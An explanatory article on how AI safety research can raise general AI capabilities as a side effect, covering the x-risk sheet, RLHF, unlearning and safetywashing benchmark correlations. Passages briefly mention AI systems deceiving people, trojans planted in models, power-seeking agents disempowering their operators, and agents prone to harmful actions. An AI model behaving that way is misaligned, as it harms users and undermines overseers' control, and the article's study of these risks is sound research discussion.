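# Judging AI safety research by its side effects on AI capabilities

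## What is a capability externality?

A capability externality is an increase in the general abilities of AI systems that a piece of safety research causes as a side effect. AI safety research tries to make AI systems less likely to cause harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. Some of its methods also make the systems better at ordinary work such as answering questions or writing software. Since 2022 a number of researchers have argued that anyone judging a safety result should weigh these gains against the safety benefit. Others think the gains are usually too small to matter, or that some of them are welcome.

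*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, reports both effects in one experiment. The team compared two language models that had gone through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. Both used the same amount of computing, but for one model the team replaced 5% of the usual training data with synthetic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. That model beat the other on 44 of 53 tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as people would want), with a mean improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It also did better on tests that have little to do with alignment, scoring 76.2% against 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 30.5% against 23.4% on SWE-Bench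 Pro, a set of realistic software engineering tasks.

The team ran those last tests to check that alignment training had not damaged the model, and reported the results under the heading "No evidence of capability degradation". Someone who worries about the pace of AI progress will notice the opposite possibility, that training developed for safety also makes a model better at science and programming. The evidence for this is decent but limited. The gains on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro are well outside sampling error, but the 4.8-point gain on competition mathematics is not, and all the results come from one pair of models.

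### General capabilities and safety gains

The term comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for researchers who want to reduce existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. The guide includes the x-risk sheet, a form researchers use to assess their own papers. It uses "general capabilities" to mean such things as a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its decision-making in typical environments and its reasoning on typical problems. The no free lunch theorem in learning theory shows that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every mathematically possible task, so an ability can be general only across the tasks that people and machines actually meet. Skill in a single application, such as climate modelling, is not a general capability under this definition.

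Nobody can test a model on every task, so researchers use a few scores that tend to rise and fall with performance on other tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-classification test, or reward in Atari games. GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro serve the same purpose for language models.

A safety gain is an improvement in some measure of safety, and the measures vary widely. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide safety research into robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting hazards such as hidden functions in a model), alignment (making the model itself less hazardous) and systemic safety (reducing dangers in the model's surroundings, such as malicious uses). A better score does not always mean a safer system, because a model can do well on some alignment tests by declining to answer. In the OpenAI experiment, the specially trained model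 refused 23.9% of requests in these tests, against 13.2% for the baseline. The team therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that both models had answered, and the gain held on 19 of 20 tests.

Most definitions of safety research include work that raises both safety and capability scores. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) limits its scope to work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and the word "merely" allows work that does both.

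### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate capability externalities with a graph that plots three models by general capabilities and a safety measure. A researcher starts with model A and wants a better safety score. Models B and C both score better on safety, but B has the same general capabilities as A, while C has greater ones. The capability externality is the difference in general capabilities between A and C.

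The safety measure alone would show progress in both cases. C's effect on total risk is much harder to determine, because intelligence can help or harm safety. A model that understands the world better can foresee and avoid harmful actions, but it also has more power to do damage, whether for its own ends or a malicious user's. A model that plans over longer periods may take fewer irreversible steps, but it can also reach more difficult goals, good or bad. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a section of Hendrycks's later textbook, applies the point to chatbots, noting that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers but that their stronger reasoning might make them better at deceiving people. Hendrycks and Mazeika connect this to the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, under which an agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without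 being honest or kind.

Many safety scores also rise on their own as models become more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika show, for example, that more accurate image classifiers tend to be better at anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those they learned from. A safety researcher could raise the anomaly-detection score by building a more accurate classifier, but the rest of the field is already doing that. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask for work that improves safety more than would happen by default. They describe this as improving the safety-capabilities balance, which is how far safety has advanced compared with general capabilities. B improves this balance, but C, as they draw it, does not.

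Real results seldom match B or C exactly. *ReSI* (2026), a safety-training method tested on four language models, comes fairly close to B. On three of the models, GPQA scores stayed level or rose, and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, changed by between −0.9 and +2.3 points. The fourth model's scores fell more, and all four scored one or two points lower on a test of following instructions. The OpenAI model moved further on both axes. Whether its balance improved depends on how many points of alignment are worth five points of GPQA. People have proposed comparing the two by ratio or by subtraction, or simply preferring results with almost no capability gain.

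The best-known candidate for a C result is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes RLHF as central to the success of ChatGPT and its predecessor InstructGPT.

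RLHF came out of alignment research. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, called it a building block in several proposals for aligning systems more capable than people. The paper presented RLHF as a method with a low "alignment tax", the performance a model loses in becoming aligned. The next month, the AI developer Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which reported severe taxes for small models. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, however, did better after RLHF on language tasks given without worked examples, gains the paper called "alignment bonuses". RLHF also made models that had first trained on computer code better programmers.

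The same improvement in a model can be called an alignment bonus or a capability externality. Developers have good reason to like the bonus, since competitors will adopt a safety method without persuasion if it also improves their products. Hendrycks and Mazeika also want safety features to cost less, but they argue that researchers could have predicted this gain. Users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences across general tasks amounts to training for intelligence. They would rather have models learn lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, than people's tastes in summaries and code.

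### Differential progress, and why "externality"

The safety-capabilities balance builds on an older proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that the world probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies even one breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. The broader term "differential progress" also covers knowledge, and means advancing protective knowledge faster than dangerous capability, whatever the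 overall speed.

Bostrom considered a development neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, which is close to what Hendrycks and Mazeika later concluded about model C. But the same passage lists superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting. Bostrom argued that its dangers will have to be faced at some point and that having it early would reduce other risks. Some of the later disagreement over side effects arises because people can prefer protective work and still want AI to go faster.

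The term "externality" comes from economics. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, describes externalities as the effects of a decision on people outside the transaction, which the price does not reflect. A factory owner counts the cost of production but ignores the neighbours' medical bills, so the factory produces more smoke than is good for society as a whole. Similarly, safety researchers get the credit for a safety gain, but if their paper also hastens the arrival of dangerous systems, the whole world shares the harm.

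The comparison with externalities in economics is imperfect. Helbling's example of a *positive* externality is research and development, because new knowledge helps people who did not pay for it. An economist with no view about AI risk would count extra points on GPQA as a positive externality too. To count them as a negative one, one must also assume that faster AI progress, given the present state of safety, adds more risk than it removes. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not go quite so far; they hold that capabilities are neither good nor bad in themselves and have mixed effects on safety. The harm is also hard to measure. Arthur Pigou, the British economist who in 1920 proposed taxing polluters, wanted the tax to equal the harm, but there is no agreed figure for the harm done by an extra point on GPQA.

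### How a paper can speed up AI

The most direct route is the one in the examples so far, where a developer who uses the method gets a stronger model. It is also the easiest to observe, because the developer can run the usual benchmarks with and without the method.

A paper can also speed up AI progress without describing a method to copy, if its findings give other people ideas. This is the usual worry about interpretability research. Training produces a model's inner workings as an enormous array of numbers that no developer wrote by hand, and interpretability researchers try to work out which parts do what. Their explanations might help an inspector catch a deceptive model, but they might also help an engineer design a better one. In an exchange soon after ChatGPT's release, Hendrycks knew of no leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability. Paul Christiano, a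 pioneer of RLHF, agreed that the side effects are not always large but thought they were often far from zero, particularly for work that greatly improves understanding of what models are doing.

Safety research can also advance capabilities indirectly, by attracting money and attention. A chatbot that makes fewer confident false statements can reach more customers, and the revenue helps pay for the next model. An impressive demonstration may bring in investors even if the underlying method is old. Hendrycks accepts that safety has commercial value and that customers are more likely to deploy systems they regard as safe, but considers the effect very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. Hendrycks adds that the same worry would apply to any public discussion of existential risk, which also draws attention to AI, and few would conclude that people should avoid the subject.

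Benchmarks measure only the gains from the method itself. A paper's results don't include gains from someone else using its idea in a design two years later, or sales that the work helps bring about.

### What counts as a capability

Christiano objects that people in this debate use "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, which he considers too vague to support the argument. Unreliability holds back many applications of machine learning, so robustness research that works in practice will make products more valuable. Honesty research will too, since confident falsehoods are a major obstacle to deployment. If commercial value is the test, most safety work that solves a present-day problem has a capability externality, and a rule against such externalities would forbid much useful research.

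Hendrycks counts only gains in general capabilities as capability externalities, not every improvement a company would pay for. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (expressing the right degree of confidence) and honesty (reporting what the model internally represents as true). Accuracy is a general capability, so a method that raises it has a capability externality. A method that only makes a model honest about what it already believes has none. In Hendrycks's view, the classification also depends on evidence about a method's effects. Training an image classifier to withstand deliberately misleading pictures tends to lower its ordinary accuracy, so it counts as safety work. If such training became the best way to raise accuracy, many capability researchers would take it up, and Hendrycks thinks safety researchers should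 then move to something else.

The narrower meaning is more workable because researchers can test for it and because it leaves the commercial effect as a separate question with its own evidence. But the two meanings nearly coincide for RLHF, the case people argue about most. Hendrycks's own list of general capabilities includes helpfulness, informativeness and the execution of clear instructions, which are the qualities that RLHF trains and that chatbot customers pay for.

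## What have researchers been asked to report about their papers' side effects?

Hendrycks and Mazeika created an x-risk sheet on which researchers report how their paper affects the balance between safety and capabilities. Conferences and funders have also introduced requirements, but these seldom address general capabilities as directly.

### The fifteen questions

Authors answer seven of the questions in writing and eight with a checkbox. Every ticked box is a warning sign, but Hendrycks and Mazeika caution that no single answer is enough to judge whether a paper reduces existential risk.

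The first eight questions concern the work's long-term effect on advanced AI. Authors explain how the work reduces existential risk (question 1), which hazards it affects directly (2) and indirectly (3), and how it might one day prevent a sudden, large loss of life (4). Hendrycks and Mazeika ask about indirect effects separately because they draw on modern accident research, which traces disasters to many interacting causes, such as a poor safety culture or pressure to meet deadlines. A paper can help with these causes without fixing a specific fault.

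Authors then tick a box if the results are fragile, for example because they depend on strong theoretical assumptions (5), or if the method relies on hand-designed features or human reliability (7). They also tick one if no practical system is ever likely to do the task much better than people (6). The reasoning is that human-level AI may solve such a problem anyway, so work on it now would make little difference. They tick question 8 if the approach trades off strongly against general capabilities or economic usefulness, since developers under competitive pressure would probably not adopt such a method unless regulation forced them to.

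The next six questions deal with the safety-capabilities balance.

- **Question 9, overview.** Authors explain how the work improves safety more than general capabilities. The simplest argument, according to Hendrycks and Mazeika, is that it improves safety and has no appreciable capability externality. They encourage authors to anticipate objections and to say what would change their minds.
- **Question 10, red teaming.** Authors play devil's advocate and describe a way in which the work could hasten general capabilities or existential risks.
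- **Question 11, general tasks.** Authors tick the box if the work makes progress on tasks that capabilities researchers already study. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard a tick as some evidence against the work, but not decisive evidence.
- **Question 12, general goals.** Authors tick the box if the work improves, or facilitates research towards, any of 19 listed goals or something similar. The list includes prediction, classification, efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and executing clear instructions.
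- **Question 13, correlation with general aptitude.** Authors tick the box if general cognitive ability or educational attainment strongly predicts how well people do at the task. Humans are the one example of general intelligence available for study, so a skill that goes with intelligence in people may also go with it in machines.
- **Question 14, safety via capabilities.** Authors tick the box if the safety gain comes along with, or because of, an advance in other capabilities or in the study of AI. A tick suggests a relatively large externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider such advances unnecessary, since rapid progress in machine learning has already given safety researchers plenty to work on.

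Question 15 leaves room for clarifications and doubts.

The sheet doesn't require any numerical answers, so a method that raises a reasoning score by a tenth of a point could get the same tick as one that raises it by ten points. Elsewhere in their guide, Hendrycks and Mazeika do recommend measuring a method's effect on benchmarks.

### A worked example: adversarial training

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the form for five existing papers, including two of their own. One of the other three introduced a form of adversarial training that became a standard way to make image classifiers harder to fool. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In adversarial training, the developer searches for the most damaging small changes during training and teaches the model to classify the altered pictures correctly.

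The case for its relevance to existential risk is an analogy. Developers often have to train an AI system on an imperfect measure of what people want. A powerful system that pursues this measure resembles an attacker because it will find unintended ways to score well, and a measure that withstands attack would leave it fewer of them. Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that limits on pixel changes may have no useful counterpart in this setting, but they expect that the training method could still carry over.

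They tick two boxes. One is question 6, presumably because people already recognise the altered pictures easily. The other is question 8, on competitive pressure. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, makes training less efficient and is harder to implement, and most deployed image classifiers don't use it.

The loss of accuracy is a weakness under another question, but it counts in the method's favour in their answer to question 9. They conclude that adversarial training improves the safety-capabilities balance because it improves security while reducing general capabilities.

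Their answer to question 10 is less straightforward, because other researchers had found that adversarial training could improve the overall performance of language models. This looks like a capability externality, and question 12 covers even work that only facilitates research towards general abilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika nevertheless leave the box for question 12 blank, explaining that the improvement was a one-off with limited room for more and was not part of the paper they were assessing.

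They make similar judgements about their own papers. One introduced 25 text adventure games that test whether an AI player behaves morally. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the team modified a popular software library to make a language model produce text faster. The paper's sheet describes this as a contribution to capabilities research but leaves question 12 blank, because other tools already offered similar speed. The other paper was about anomaly detection, which might help developers choose the most informative examples to train on. Its sheet also leaves question 12 blank, because research on anomaly detection had little connection to research on choosing training examples.

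These are reasonable judgements, but they mean that researchers may leave the box blank even when they know of a capability gain, because they consider it small or someone else's doing. To find out why a box is blank, a reader has to check the written answers.

### Too costly or too useful

A safety method that makes a model much worse at ordinary work gets a tick on question 8, and one that makes the model better is likely to get ticks on questions 11 to 14. If the questions are applied strictly, only methods with almost no effect on capabilities avoid these ticks, which is a hard standard for anything that changes how a model learns.

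There is more room between the two than this suggests. Question 8 asks about *strong* trade-offs, so a method can lose a little accuracy and still pass. It also covers economic usefulness, so a method that customers value but that doesn't raise general capabilities could leave this box and most of the later ones blank. Some honesty training might be an example.

Still, some kinds of research fit the form much more easily than others, and tools that inspect a model fit it best. One of the five example papers presents a way to find trojans, which are hidden functions that an attacker plants in a model and later activates with a particular input. Hendrycks and Mazeika leave questions 8, 11 and 14 blank for this paper, and argue that the procedure is too specific to trojans to help much with general capabilities.

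It is harder for training methods to meet these criteria. Adversarial training fails because it trades off against general performance. RLHF avoids that problem, but the qualities it trains are on the list in question 12. The OpenAI training that raised both alignment and science scores would have trouble with the same question. Even research on the motives of AI systems can involve a trade-off. In their sheet for a mathematical paper on why optimal agents tend to seek power, Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that reducing this tendency makes AI systems less economically valuable, much as an employer may find workers without ambition less desirable. They add that power-seeking systems could destroy far more value in the long run, for instance by disempowering the people who operate them.

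No one seems to have counted how much safety research would pass both tests. The share would be high in monitoring and lower in alignment training.

The ticks are also not grounds for rejection. Hendrycks and Mazeika comment on question 8 that a costly method is not viable "without firm regulations to require it". If governments did require robustness, the cost would matter much less. If a method improves capabilities, developers will adopt it without being forced, so the issue is instead whether its safety gain is large enough to justify the externality.

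### How researchers have answered

Several teams have published sheets for their own papers. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) studied patterns of activity inside language models that correspond to concepts such as honesty and harmfulness. They could change a model's behavior by strengthening or weakening these patterns. In answer to question 9, they wrote that the work does not broadly improve general capabilities because the underlying model "is fixed and has its behavior nudged".

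This is plausible, but one of their own results complicates it. The method raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over simply asking the model. Whether this is a capability externality depends on whether the gain is in accuracy or honesty. Zou and colleagues describe it as a gain in honesty, citing earlier evidence that models often represent the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. If so, the model has learned nothing new, but a user who wants correct answers still has a more capable assistant. The team did not discuss this gain in its sheet.

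For question 10, Zou and colleagues chose a different kind of risk. If people believe that researchers can now detect deceptive AI systems, they may worry less about deception, and companies or countries may race harder. Hendrycks and Mazeika, both on the team, had considered a similar objection in their guide. They accepted that safety work could create a false sense of security but thought the more pressing problem was that many companies had no credible safety effort at all.

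*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) presents a test for knowledge that could help someone build biological or cyber weapons, and an "unlearning" method that removes such knowledge from a trained model. In answer to question 9 on the paper's sheet, the team wrote that unlearning removes specific capabilities and does not improve general ones.

The worrying side effect here is damage to useful knowledge. In a separate exercise, the team used the method to remove school and university subjects from a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing physics lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 58.6% to 56.6%. Removing law lowered it to 50.8%, and accuracy in jurisprudence, which the team meant to preserve, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. Losses this large would be relevant to question 8, because a developer would hesitate to sell a model that had lost knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The team acknowledged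 that the method was imprecise and, in its answer to question 15, warned that unlearning might also weaken beneficial and defensive uses.

A team that built a benchmark for automated attacks on chatbots noted that tools for finding weaknesses in a chatbot's defences could also find its mistakes on ordinary tasks. Fixing those mistakes would make AI systems more reliable and give companies a stronger incentive to let them work autonomously. The team judged that the benefit against misuse currently outweighed this side effect. It also reported that its version of adversarial training did not significantly reduce a language model's score on a test of conversation, so the large performance loss recorded for image classifiers may not occur in chatbots.

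The most candid sheet comes from a paper on RLHF with teachers of uneven expertise, where the system has to work out which person to ask about which part of a task. The researchers expected a net benefit, though they were uncertain, because better learning from feedback would let AI keep up on tasks that are hard to specify, such as alignment research itself. But they also wrote that this kind of learning had already produced large capability gains in language models, and that improving it further might produce more and could hasten existential risk. They referred readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposing view. Their experiments used small simulated control problems and did not advance any applied task, so the concern was about where the research might lead. Under question 8, they wrote that they knew of no strong trade-off with capabilities, which makes the sheet the opposite of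 the one for adversarial training.

Another team went further, saying in answer to question 9 that it had intentionally removed all ideas about AI capabilities from its paper. The team tested AI systems on tasks where people cannot easily check the answers, by looking for contradictions. For example, a chess program should give a position without pawns or castling rights the same evaluation after someone rotates the board. The team left questions 11 to 14 blank and noted that developers might still improve their systems by trying to pass the tests, as they might with any evaluation. Readers cannot check what the team left out, so they have to trust its judgement about which ideas were dangerous and whether the remaining ones were harmless.

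The form also suits some papers badly. Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, argued that people should consider the values in AI systems at four levels, from the individual to the global. They described no algorithm and trained no model. In reply to question 10, they wrote that their framework could speed up progress in general capabilities only in the way that any comprehensive model of society might help people integrate technology into it. That is a fair answer, but readers learn little from it about the safety-capabilities balance.

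Answers to question 10 vary the most across these sheets, partly because Hendrycks and Mazeika worded it so that authors may describe a way to hasten either general capabilities or existential risks. The *WMDP* team wrote that its benchmark might serve as a roadmap for malicious users. Zou and colleagues wrote about complacency, and the risk in the example sheet on trojans is that armies would trust AI more. These are real concerns, but a team can raise one without considering whether its method would make a better model. Splitting the question in two would remove that option.

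In 2022, the organisers of a workshop on machine-learning safety at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, set aside $50,000 in awards for researchers who adequately explained how their papers related to existential risk from AI. They offered the same amount in prizes for the best papers, according to their announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*. Entrants for the existential-risk awards had to engage with existing arguments about that risk rather than just express general concern.

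The practice does not seem to have spread. The sheet in *The WMDP Benchmark*, from March 2024, appears to be the latest, though newer ones may exist, since sheets usually sit in appendices that are hard to search. If researchers have stopped using the form, the published sheets are a small sample from people who were already interested in the question. They show how such people can assess a side effect, but they are poor evidence of how the average safety researcher would answer.

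### Conference impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, covering its ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. The rule applied to the whole conference, including papers on safety and papers on faster training. The following year the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist, in which authors indicate whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society. They can also answer that the item does not apply.

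The checklist is quicker to complete than an x-risk sheet and covers a much wider range of harms to society, including unfair treatment, loss of privacy, pollution and misuse. But authors do not have to compare a safety gain with a capability gain. Someone who has made language models better at reasoning can list this as a benefit to society and mention privacy as the drawback. Even an honest and detailed statement may not mention capability externalities.

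*The WMDP Benchmark* includes both a discussion of broader impacts and an x-risk sheet, so the two can be compared. In the discussion, the team considers how governments might use the benchmark, how unlearning could hamper defenders, and why that problem is worse in cybersecurity than in biology. Most cybersecurity knowledge is useful for both attack and defence, whereas removing a model's knowledge of historical bioweapons programmes probably loses little of value. The discussion is more informative about the consequences of the work than most of the sheet, but only the sheet directly addresses whether the method improves general capabilities.

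### Funding rules

Funders can screen research before it begins. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, launched in 2023, excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of better standard performance, such as higher accuracy on ordinary tasks. It would not have funded, for example, a plan to build a more accurate image classifier because accurate classifiers are also better at spotting anomalies.

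The Foundation's rule resembles question 14 of the x-risk sheet but was easier to satisfy. Authors must tick question 14 if safety advances *along with* capabilities, whereas the rule applied only to proposals in which better performance was the main source of the safety gain. It therefore let many capability externalities through. For example, a proposal to develop RLHF, which trains models on human feedback, would probably have passed because the training itself makes models less harmful, however much it also improves their ability to follow instructions.

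The scope of the Singapore Consensus has a similar gap. Both rules exclude ordinary capabilities research presented as safety work, which helps funders with limited budgets, but neither requires applicants to estimate how much a genuine safety project would add to general capabilities or explain why the safety gain would be worth it.

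## How can the capability side effect of a finished paper be measured?

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure both how much their method improves a safety metric, such as a classifier's accuracy when someone is trying to fool it, and how it changes scores that correlate with general capabilities, such as ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. A more cautious researcher can then check whether the capability change is close to zero.

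These numbers are hard to interpret by themselves, because many safety scores rise whenever models get better. Researchers also need to know how much safety improvement usually comes with a capability gain of that size. They can estimate this by plotting safety scores against capability scores for a range of models that have had no special safety treatment.

### The ImageNet trend

Hendrycks and Mazeika made such a plot for anomaly detection, comparing the ImageNet accuracy of various classifiers with their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a standard measure of detection. The AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous picture a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

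More accurate classifiers tend to have a higher AUROC, so the models lie around a rising line. Extended to perfect accuracy, the line reaches an AUROC of only about 88%. On that trend, a classifier that never mislabelled an ImageNet picture would still rank about one pair in eight in the wrong order. The line might bend near the top, but this extrapolation suggests that better classifiers alone will not solve anomaly detection, and that researchers need methods that lift models above the line.

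The trend also makes it possible to split a method's safety gain into two parts. In the following example, only the 88% comes from the real plot. Assume that each extra point of accuracy normally brings half a point of AUROC:

predicted AUROC = 88 − 0.5 × (100 − accuracy)

A team starts with a model on the line, with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 78%, and tries three methods.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Gain in AUROC | Part the trend predicts | Part above the trend |
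|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 82% | 84% | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Q | 88% | 82% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| R | 76% | 80% | 2 | −2 | 4 |

Method Q is a capability advance that brings the usual safety improvement. Method P mostly improves safety, but it also raises accuracy by two points, and the split does not remove that capability externality. Method R has the smallest raw gain but does much better than the trend, because a model with only 76% accuracy would normally have an AUROC of 76%. Adversarial training gets credit in a similar way. Scoring methods by their gain above the trend therefore favors those that damage a model's ordinary performance, even if no developer would use them.

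The split also depends on the slope of the trend. If each point of accuracy normally brought a full point of AUROC, P's gain above the trend would fall from 5 to 4, while Q's would fall from 0 to −4. An error in the slope matters most for methods with large capability gains, which are the ones people argue about.

### From one benchmark to many

ImageNet accuracy is a reasonable summary of an image classifier's capabilities, but language models do many kinds of work, so they need a broader measure. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built one in *Safetywashing* and used it to examine dozens of safety benchmarks. Hendrycks, a co-author, supplied the idea.

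They began with 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering areas such as common sense, medical knowledge, logic and mathematics. They tested 27 base models, which are trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions. They put the benchmark scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. A model's value on this sum is its capabilities score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark scores among chat models and 78% among base models. Among chat models, it ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

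For each safety benchmark, the team then ranked the models by safety and by capabilities score and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship and −100% means the reverse order. They adjusted every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
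|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| ANLI | Questions people wrote to fool earlier models | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% |
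| GCG | Refusing harmful requests despite an automated attack | −28% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capabilities that strongly is hard to distinguish from another capability test. The team treated correlations below 40% as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. Developers can raise their scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model, and the team calls presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing".

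One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions leave out the information needed for an answer, to show whether a model relies on stereotypes. Others include the information and mainly test reading comprehension. BBQ's creators presented the second kind only as a comparison, and scores on it had a 77% correlation with capabilities. Ren and colleagues found that developers, including Google DeepMind, still reported those scores as a safety result.

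The line between safety and capability benchmarks had become blurred. The OpenAI team that trained a model for honesty and caution used GPQA to check for damage to its general abilities, but the researchers who created GPQA hoped it would help people learn to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, which is a safety goal. Benchmarks with similar descriptions can also correlate very differently with general capabilities. ANLI and GCG both test resistance to deliberate attack, but ANLI's correlation is strongly positive and GCG's is negative. Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which safety problems will shrink as models improve, and asked the designers of new safety benchmarks to report the correlation.

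### Results with newer models

The study is now dated. Its chat models include Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, which the team found were well behind GPT-4o even in 2024. Later work has found weaker relationships, though with different tests.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models take harmful actions when working as agents, in areas such as cybersecurity. Its capability measure was the ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which come from users' votes. The correlation between its safety score and those ratings was only about 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top of the ratings but among the most prone to harmful actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much less prone to them. A year earlier, Ren and colleagues had classed Chatbot Arena as an alignment benchmark and found that it largely tracked capability.

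*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, compares older and newer models more directly. The correlation between capability and a measure of misalignment was −0.45 among the 21 models in the original sample, +0.07 among 19 models added in July 2026, and −0.16 for all 40 together. The sample is still small, and the uncertainty range for the combined figure includes the original value, so it is unclear whether the relationship has weakened. Within individual companies, the correlations varied in sign and averaged near zero. Models from different companies had different safety scores even when their GPQA and MMLU scores were similar.

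Choosing a single safety score has also become harder. *DeepSight* (2026) compared 14 models on several severe risks, such as deception, and no model came first on more than two of them. A method that improves one of these scores may do nothing for the others, so a paper that reports only one safety metric may overstate its benefit.

A score may also reflect a provider's moderation system rather than the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores because their providers' moderation systems blocked every attack before it reached the model. The other models scored between 0.17 and 0.89. Correlating these scores with capability would attribute the effect of the moderation systems to the two models.

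The newer findings conflict less with those of 2024 than they may seem to, because the later studies mostly tested behaviour. Ren and colleagues had already found that scores on a test of moral knowledge rose with capability while scores on tests of behaviour, such as sycophancy, did not, though they drew this distinction cautiously. No one seems to have repeated the whole 2024 analysis with current models, so the proportion of today's safety benchmarks that track capability is unknown.

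### Comparing models and testing a technique

A correlation across models shows how safety and capability have moved together in the past, but a single technique can affect them differently, even on the same benchmark.

The Brier score is a common measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Ren and colleagues split it into a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly and always states 70% confidence, while another answers 90% correctly and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, where lower is better. Across the chat models in the study, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on MMLU, compared with 20.1% for the calibration error alone.

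Suppose the first model states 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. If researchers teach it to state 70%, the score improves to 0.21, and the whole improvement is in calibration. A benchmark that mostly reflects capability when people compare models can therefore measure a real safety gain when they change only one thing about a single model. The same may be true of TruthfulQA. Its 81% correlation with capability is a reason to distrust a developer who cites a higher score for a larger model, but it doesn't show whether the 18-point gain that Zou and colleagues produced in a fixed model came from honesty or accuracy.

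A positive correlation may also partly reflect safety research, because newer models are usually more capable and developers have applied more safety research to them. A reader raised this objection soon after the study appeared, and added that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with more safety training. One member of the team agreed that the correlations were not causal and might not hold for later models. The team meant the correlations as a starting point for finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow, and the method worked best among models with similar training.

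The study's own figures support the objection. Among base models, the correlation between capability and refusing harmful requests was −65.5%, because the stronger models were more likely to comply. Among chat models it was −18.2%. On the BBQ questions with missing information, the correlation with capability changed from 31% among base models to −37% among chat models. The two groups don't match exactly, but many of the chat models are versions of the base models with chat training added, so that training is the most likely explanation for much of the change.

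If past safety work has made the trend steeper, we will count some of that work's benefits as expected gains when we separate expected from above-trend gains. A new technique of the same kind will then appear to add less than it does.

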